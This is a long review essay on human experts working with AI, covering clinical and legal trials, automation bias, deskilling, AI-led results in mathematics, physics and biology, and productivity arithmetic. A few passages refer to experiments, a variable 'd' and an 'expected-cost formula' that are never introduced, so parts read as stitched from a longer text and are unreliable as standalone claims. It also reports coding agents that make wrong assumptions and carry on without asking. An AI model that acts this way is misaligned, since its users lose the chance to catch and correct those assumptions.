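The best-known evidence that doctors waste good advice comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and conventional reference sources, or with the conventional sources alone. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, and earned marks for their possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests they proposed. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians averaged 519 seconds a case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could also be chance. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that GPT-4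 alone scored 92 per cent.

The physicians could have scored much higher by copying the model's answers. The scores don't show why they did worse than the model. Some may have seen a good answer and distrusted it, while others may have asked narrow questions and never seen one. Written cases favour the model, because they contain information that a doctor normally has to get from the patient.

In an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), AI predictions did not reliably improve radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 50 per cent, and the AI reports a result that is nine times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without it. The chance should rise to 90 per cent, but a radiologist who triples the odds instead of multiplying them by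 nine will stop at 75 per cent. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. If the AI's result reflects a shadow that the radiologist had already noticed, 90 per cent is too high because it counts the same evidence twice.

Both experiments used AI that is now several generations old, and later trials have found better results for doctors using AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes two of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about how to manage patients, but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Sánchez's review describes the 2024 experiment as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning,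 and so misses this change. The later trials overturn the finding that AI doesn't help doctors with such cases, but doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

How doctors and AI divide the work may matter as much as the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that doctors benefit more when they have had training in AI or follow a set procedure for working with it. The largest test of a set procedure is MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening in 105,934 women. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Neither false alarms nor cancers that appeared between screening rounds were more common. Radiologists can clearly make use of good AI advice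 on a narrow, repetitive task, but MASAI had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or believe the system is better than they are. Researchers usually measure the bias by planting errors in the output and counting how many people accept them.

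Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced radiologists. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even then the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong rating more often than the right one.

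These figures compare good advice with bad, so part of the fall is the loss of helpful advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports an experiment in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no advice, which is a better baseline. It adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. An expert's *d* is therefore likely to be lowest on the problems where checking matters most. Some of this deference is not specific to AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people were less accurate after inaccurate advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

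Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw correct suggestions, and the other saw suggestions containing serious, deliberate errors. About 70 per cent of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with correct suggestions scored 84.9 per cent, and the other scored 14 percentage points lower.

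AI-Rx, a health-care newsletter, attributes this difference to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without any. If the errors had no effect on physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 20 points.

Studies that plant errors in AI output show how people respond to a mistake, but not how often they will meet one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent, and only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The rate was low mainly because the AI was wrong only 120 times.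 The pathologists resisted most of those wrong answers, and the 12 harmful cases amount to one in ten.

Other pathologists did less well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments, it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

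A model's explanation of its own answer may not help an expert spot a mistake, because an explanation for a wrong answer can be just as persuasive as one for a correct answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer often failed to improve on their first diagnosis, or got worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

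AI errors in legal work include invented cases and quotations, which a lawyer can check by looking them up. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently, with the weakest students gaining most. In *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, a researcher on a later trial says that correcting AI-assisted legal work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

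That later trial, by Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), tested two newer kinds of tool on law students. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answer on them. Both improved the quality of the students' work and their productivity. Students with o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much of it as students without AI. Vincent AI's design prevented the kind of inventions that users had failed to catch. Because the participants were students, the trial can't show how many of the inventions an experienced lawyer would have caught.

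Expertise reduces the harm from bad advice but doesn't eliminate it. The strongest direct comparison by experience is the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists. Its results are consistent with those of the experiment with 20 professionals, in which experts did better than novices but several still handed in circular models.

### Whether doctors lose a skill they already have

A doctor who looks at thousands of images with AI highlights may gradually search less carefully when the highlights are absent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their study included 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before the doctors began routinely using an AI detection system and some after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent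 of the colonoscopies before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of about a fifth.

The drop is large enough to matter for patients, but the study was not a randomised trial. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes over the same period, such as heavier workloads or a different mix of patients, could have contributed. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients. Sánchez treats the result as a possible effect that still needs testing.

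Even if the loss is real, patients may not be worse off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The two studies involved different doctors and patients, so we can't subtract one effect from the other. But doctors who always have the system may still find more adenomas than they used to. The loss would matter when the system fails, or when it misses a growth that an alert doctor would have seen.

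One small study suggests that training with AI may instead improve doctors' skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained without it. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

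### Whether beginners acquire the skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI prevents people from learning a skill in the first place. This was the Anthropic trial in which AI barely sped up programmers who were new to a Python library. The 52 participants had two short tasks to complete with the library, Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

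The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, possibly because the programmers with AI had met fewer faults. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had caused them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. AI saved the group little time because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant.

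Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant, with very different results:

| How programmers used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
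| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and each group is very small, so the more successful ones may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, the table suggests that the damage came from relying on the assistant instead of thinking the problem through. People who asked for explanations took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Similarly, in the Argentine experiment on education and AI, heavy users who worked slowly retained much more than those who worked quickly.

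The participants took the quiz right after an hour's work, so it didn't measure what people would know after using Trio for a year. They also had no job that required them to learn Trio, and they were told to finish as fast as possible. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require even less of the user, but they did not test one. They studied people learning something new, so their result doesn't show that experienced programmers who use AI forget what they already know.

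Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed people for longer and in their own profession. They studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American law firms for three months and gave a randomly chosen two-thirds access to an AI writing assistant. After about 10 days and again after about 90, all the lawyers drafted part of a patent application for a fictitious invention, and those with access used the assistant. Everyone then corrected a faulty application without AI. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool.

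Access to AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at the first test and 0.38 at the second. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than their seniors, according to Park (2026) in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a detailed summary in Korean. On the correction task without AI, senior lawyers who had spent three months with the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that their scores split into more strong and more weak ones.

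The same tool therefore made the workers' output more equal but widened the differences in their own skill. Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (*The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). In his view, only people who already understood the work well could use the assistant to improve their understanding. A senior lawyer can compare a suggested claim with hundreds of earlier ones and learn from the difference, but a junior may not know whether the suggestion is better or worse.

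The finding about juniors is much weaker than the headlines suggest, because only 24 of them completed the task without AI, and only seven of those were in the comparison group. The margin of error is therefore roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the trial detecting it. The trial does not show that AI harmed them either. About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before the final task, leaving 91 who finished (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

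Google had a stake in the result. According to Lichtenberg, Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven researchers, and all the law firms do patent work for it. Blind grading makes it harder for these interests to affect the scores, and a finding that juniors learned nothing would do little to promote the tool.

A 2026 trial with law students at the University of Minnesota was more encouraging. Midwest Frontier AI reports that about 100 students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, some from the start of a legal problem and others only to edit their work at the end. Those who used it from the start did better later, even when they no longer had it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Schwarcz, one of the researchers. AI may have helped them understand the material before they had to apply it. Both groups used AI at some point, so the trial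 doesn't compare using AI with not using it.

Together, the trials make it hard to argue that AI destroys skill in general. What people learn seems to depend on whether they use AI to understand the work or to avoid it, and on how much they know beforehand. No trial has lasted long enough to show whether a junior who starts out with AI becomes a competent senior. That question matters more if employers also offer fewer junior jobs.

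### Whether judgement remains a human advantage

Even experts who keep their skills will lose their advantage if models learn to judge better than they do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of research judgement, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results, on eight AI research problems, such as selecting a model's training data. A model or a human expert described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so the participants' programming ability made little difference.

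Each participant could use a single Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, for 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 experts, with at least two working on each problem, and took the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' every 14.6 months.

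The experts in TasteVal could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal therefore shows that Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than unaided experts, but not whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than the model alone. So far, doctors working with AI have not clearly done better than AI alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn had also done part of the judging in advance. They chose the problems, and participants could quickly find out how well each attempt had scored, whereas researchers usually have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, and the second figure is probably too low because the experts had been able to see their scores.

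The researchers also looked for original ideas, but every component of the 540 solutions submitted by models, and of the experts' solutions, already appeared in the existing literature. Experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied by chance when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

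Models seem weaker at deciding which questions are worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at predicting the specific approaches.

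*IdeaTaste* and TASTE, a test by Anthropic, both reward a model for agreeing with people. TASTE compares a model's preferences with those of experienced researchers across 92 pairs of proposals on AI safety. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers only about 77 per cent of the time. A model would lose marks for preferring a better proposal than the one researchers favoured, or for proposing a good study that nobody carried out in 2026. Such tests can show that a model's taste still differs from that of human researchers, but not whether it is better.

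## What mathematicians, scientists and programmers report from their own work

In real work, unlike in tests such as TasteVal, somebody has to choose the problem, decide whether the answer is right and work out what it means. First-hand accounts describe how people and AI divide this work, which trials and usage records rarely do. These accounts can also show that something is possible, since one genuine example is enough.

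Experts' accounts of AI successes are poor evidence of how often AI succeeds. When Google DeepMind ran its research system Aletheia on 700 open mathematical problems, only 6.5 per cent of the answers were useful, The Decoder reports. A reader who heard only about the successes would have thought the system far more reliable. Newer models do much better, but it is still impossible to work out a success rate from a list of solved problems without knowing the number of attempts.

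Such accounts also don't show what would have happened without AI. Abhijit Chakraborty, a physicist at Virginia Tech, told APS News (2026) that AI can turn a four- or five-hour coding task into a 10- to 15-minute conversation. That would be at least 16 times as fast, but it is his impression, not a measurement. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

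### A counterexample that anyone can check

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture held that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, so it can always be reversed.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that breaks this rule. Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

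(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check by substitution that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that it never sends neighbouring points to the same place. Finding the map was far harder than checking it, because about 1,300 terms had to cancel.

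Experts were more useful for explaining the result than for confirming it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, reconstructed the map from simpler ideas. A cubic expression that is the product of three different linear ones can be split into a linear and a quadratic expression in three ways, depending on which linear factor is separated from the other two. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, but a small change to one pair never turns it into another. Tao then showed that a suitable selection of these pairs can be described by three freely chosen numbers, as the conjecture requires. He had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for why this last step works. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

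Even on this subject, a user needed some prior knowledge to avoid being misled. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude wrongly rejected the premise, saying that nobody had found a counterexample (Cook 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*).

### A guided proof and an unguided one

Every whole number splits into primes in only one way, but in some larger number systems this fails. An object called the class group measures how badly. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups, and in December 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof of one case. The proof shows that, in one family of number systems, class groups have on average exactly 2 elements that return to the starting point when multiplied by themselves five times. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding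 result for three in 1971 but had made no further progress since.

Two teams of AI agents, running on an internal version of Gemini 4, worked on the problem with one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (凤凰网, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* that the papers credit the agents with generating the arguments. Pagano guided the agents, and was well prepared to do so because he had been one of the mathematicians on *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced Aletheia. To find out how much his guidance mattered, DeepMind would have to run the same agents without him, or with someone who knew less number theory.

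In October 2026, AI produced a result without such a guide. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can each be made true or false so that every condition on them is met. Each condition names three statements, says whether each should be true or false, and requires at least one of the three to be as specified. With *n* statements there are 2^*n* combinations to try, or about a million billion when *n* is 50. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*, whatever the method, an idea known as the exponential time hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a method that avoids exponential growth, producing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) with no human input. OpenAI's model independently refuted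 the hypothesis at about the same time.

Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to make the paper clearer, but its page is still labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, giving up some of the method's speed for simplicity. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advises readers to start with O'Donnell's version.

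| | Jacobian counterexample | Cohen–Lenstra case | 3-SAT algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who posed the problem | Mathematicians, long before; Mathew raised it again | Cohen and Lenstra, 1984 | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 |
| Who found the answer | Claude Fable, working with Alpöge | AI agents, guided by Pagano | Claude, with no human input |
| How it was checked | Short calculation; proof-checking software | Proof-checking software | Proof-checking software |
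| What people added afterwards | Explanations of why it works | Too recent to say | Clearer writing and simpler proofs |

People had posed all three problems and established that they mattered before the AI began. That also took expert judgement, mostly from people other than those using the AI.

AI also helps simplify proofs. In October, OpenAI released a proof that certain possible irregularities in the distribution of primes, called Landau–Siegel zeros, don't exist. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant shorter proof through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model, and says that "no human originality is claimed", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help shorten the argument to three pages. Barreto had been trying to make it more elementary, a goal that took judgement about what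 makes a proof good but not a professor's experience.

### What a machine check covers

Until recently, only human experts could check a long new proof. Now an author or an AI model can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. In the expected-cost formula, this raises the chance of catching an error in the reasoning to nearly 100 per cent, even for a user who couldn't follow the proof.

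Ordinary written proofs don't have this protection. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI first reported that an internal model had solved six of ten problems, then lowered the number to five after one solution turned out to have a logical flaw. People at OpenAI had already helped select the best answers.

Computers can also check proofs that are too long for any expert to check by hand. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The formal proof has about 17 million lines, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

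Lean checks only the statement it is given, which may not be the one the programmer meant to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that one time limit covers every possible input to a program, but instead writes that every input has some time limit. Lean would accept a proof of the second statement, which looks similar but shows only that the program eventually stops on every input.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did this for OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found that the statement was correct, though for a slightly slower algorithm than the one in the paper. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed version, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Copies of one model may share a misunderstanding, so a human or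 a different AI model is more useful for this check than another copy.

Lean also can't show what a result is good for. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so it doesn't make solving 3-SAT faster in practice. The refutation matters because many theorems about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis. Fortnow adds that those problems may still be as hard as people thought, even though one argument for their difficulty no longer holds.

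Understanding a proof is different from knowing that it is correct. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present it, his supervisor interrupted to ask for the intuition behind it, and he had none. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales told Quanta Magazine that he starts by asking an AI for the main ideas of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

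Experts also still have to settle who deserves credit, because a proof checker can confirm each step but not where the idea for it came from. In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

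### When the model corrects the physicists

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, wanted to test AI on questions whose answers it could not have memorised. Raju and colleagues asked other physicists for small, unpublished results, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day to work out. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the human answers on nearly 90 per cent of the 50 problems, after a single prompt and at a cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

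The researchers then showed Astra the human solutions to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra instead pointed out subtle mistakes in the human solutions. It had solved 49 of the 50 problems correctly, so roughly one in ten of the experts' own answers had been wrong. The physicists still had to judge whether Astra's objections were right.

Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day. He says it produces comments on nearly all of them, though that doesn't mean nearly all contain serious errors. Karch gets his subscription free from OpenAI. Still, he has found a use for AI on work he knows extremely well, which is where METR's programmers gained least in early 2025. He probably benefits because he asks it to find what he missed rather than repeat what he can do quickly.

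Juan Maldacena, a leading theoretical physicist, told Kagan-Kans that physicists use AI for calculations that used to be too long to do. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculations by hand. Unlike a doctoral student, he already knew what the question was and that it had an answer. The thesis may also have been in the model's training data. Raju's problems largely avoid this concern because they were unpublished.

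The blog 4gravitons draws a similar distinction about a project in which Claude, with little guidance, took the next step in an existing line of physics research for about $1,000. The blogger thinks the project shows a lot about what a physicist with $1,000 to spare can now do, but little about whether AI can make discoveries that define a field.

### A disputed discovery in biology

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, and a dispute in autumn 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what human experts contributed to a discovery. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

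Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). Anthropic says that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them, The New York Times reported in September.

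Both sides could be telling the truth. Two groups that search the same public databases for the same kind of oddity may well find the same thing. People can also steer a search without suggesting the answer. Suppose 950 agents return 400 unusual groups of genes, and a biologist picks the one worth a closer look. The agents did nearly all of the work, but without the biologist the discovery would have been one line in a list of 400. If the biologist had also chosen which databases to search and which features counted as unusual, their contribution would be larger, but a count of agents and hours would include none of it.

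A full record of the instructions, the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them would help to settle the matter. It might not show how valuable the discovery is, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do.

### Programmers since late 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind about coding agents within three months. In October 2025 he said they had been no help overall with nanochat, a small language-model project he wrote largely by hand, perhaps because its code was so unlike the models' training data. In a post on X the following January, he said he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code by hand in November to having agents write about 80 per cent of it in December.

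Karpathy still watched the agents closely. He wrote that they now made conceptual errors, like those of a hasty junior programmer, rather than syntax errors. They made wrong assumptions and carried on without asking, and they wrote elaborate code when much shorter code would do. A novice could easily miss both faults because the program may still run. He felt he was working much faster but found it hard to say by how much, because he was also doing work he would not otherwise have done.

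*Anthropic vs. the U.S. Government, Nano Banana's Makeover, Frontier Agent Management*, a 2026 issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives an example of such a fault. When asked to write code that calls an OpenAI model, Claude Opus 4.6 used an older interface instead of the one OpenAI recommends. The newer interface had been available for a year, but the training data contained many more examples of the old one. A programmer who had never heard of the newer interface would have had no reason to object. DeepLearning.AI had a reason to stress the problem, because the newsletter was introducing a tool that gives agents up-to-date documentation. Such a tool also makes the programmer's own knowledge less necessary.

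Mike Judge, a programmer with decades of experience, tested his own impressions of AI for *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025). For six weeks, he tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. He was about 21 per cent slower with AI, though he had too few tasks to rule out chance. He also argued that if AI made programmers several times as productive, there should be a surge in new apps and games, but he found none in the release figures. Judge used the tools of mid-2025, before the change that Karpathy describes, so the two accounts don't contradict each other, but only Judge compared working with AI to working without it.

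### How far expertise still matters

Nearly all of these accounts come from experts, so they can't show how much a beginner would have gained from the same tools. Pagano, Tao and Karpathy clearly used what they knew. Someone who knew less might have made no progress with the same AI, or might have achieved most of what they did, and the 3-SAT result makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

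The mathematicians' accounts cast the most doubt on the claim about expert judgement. When a machine can check the answer, people no longer need expertise to spot a faulty argument, which helps the less expert most. Experts can also be wrong about what is worth trying. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note on why researchers believed that several well-known problems had no faster solution. One reason was that many people had looked for one and failed. The note acknowledged that this was not mathematical evidence. A long record of human failure is now an even weaker guide to what AI can find.

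Physicists rely more on judgement when their work goes beyond well-defined calculations. In quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum theory, AI can produce consistent theories that no available experiment can test, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). The article found no major physical discovery led by AI. An experienced theorist may be better than a student at telling which of these theories deserve attention, but neither can find out who was right without an experiment.

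## Why faster tasks do not bring equally more valuable work

AI usually speeds up work more than it increases the work's value, for two reasons. Most jobs have some steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as the experiments that would test a theory of quantum gravity, and these limit how much more a person can deliver. People also do more of a task when AI makes it quicker, including work that was never worth doing by hand.

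### How the slow parts of a job limit the whole

Suppose someone keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions after getting AI. Let *f* be the share of their time that went on tasks AI can help with, before they had it, and *s* the number of times faster those tasks become. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much faster a program will run on extra processors. A lawyer who spends 30 per cent of the week drafting, and drafts three times as fast with AI, gets through the week's work 1 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 1.25, times as fast. A programmer who spends half the week coding, and codes ten times as fast, gets through the week's work 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast.

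In a 40-hour week, AI cuts the programmer's 20 hours of coding to two, but 20 hours of meetings, planning and review remain, so the overall speed-up is about 1.8. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up would only reach 2, so a better coding model would add little. If AI also did half of the remaining work ten times as fast, the speed-up would rise to about 3.1.

In the formula, *f* is the share of working time the task would take without AI, which is easy to confuse with the share it takes with AI. In its analysis of Claude Code transcripts, METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, four times as fast as by hand, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours out of a total of 20, so *f* is 80 per cent. The researcher has done 20 hours' work in eight, 2.5 times as fast. Using 50 per cent, the share of time spent coding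 with AI, would give a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

### When people change what they do

The formula no longer gives the value gain if people can move their time between activities. METR illustrates this with an engineer who spends an hour on each document and an hour on each pull request, and finishes four of each in a day. If AI halves the time a pull request takes and the engineer keeps the same mix, they can finish 5.33 of each, a gain of 33 per cent, as the formula predicts. If they instead keep spending half the day on each activity, they can finish four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so they are working 50 per cent faster on the new mix.

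The gain in value depends on how well extra code can make up for missing documents. If every pull request is useless without its own document, the engineer should keep the old mix, and the gain is 33 per cent. METR also tries measuring value as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. By that measure, the new mix is worth 41 per cent more than the original day's work.

METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the value gain always lies between the two speed gains:

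speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

The next table extends the example to other cases, including the lawyer and the programmer. It weights each activity by its original share of the working day, so people do best to keep dividing their hours as before.

| Share of time AI affects | Speed-up there | Speed gain on old tasks | Value gain | Speed gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
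| 30% | 3 times | 1.25 times | 1.39 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.33 times | 1.41 times | 1.5 times |
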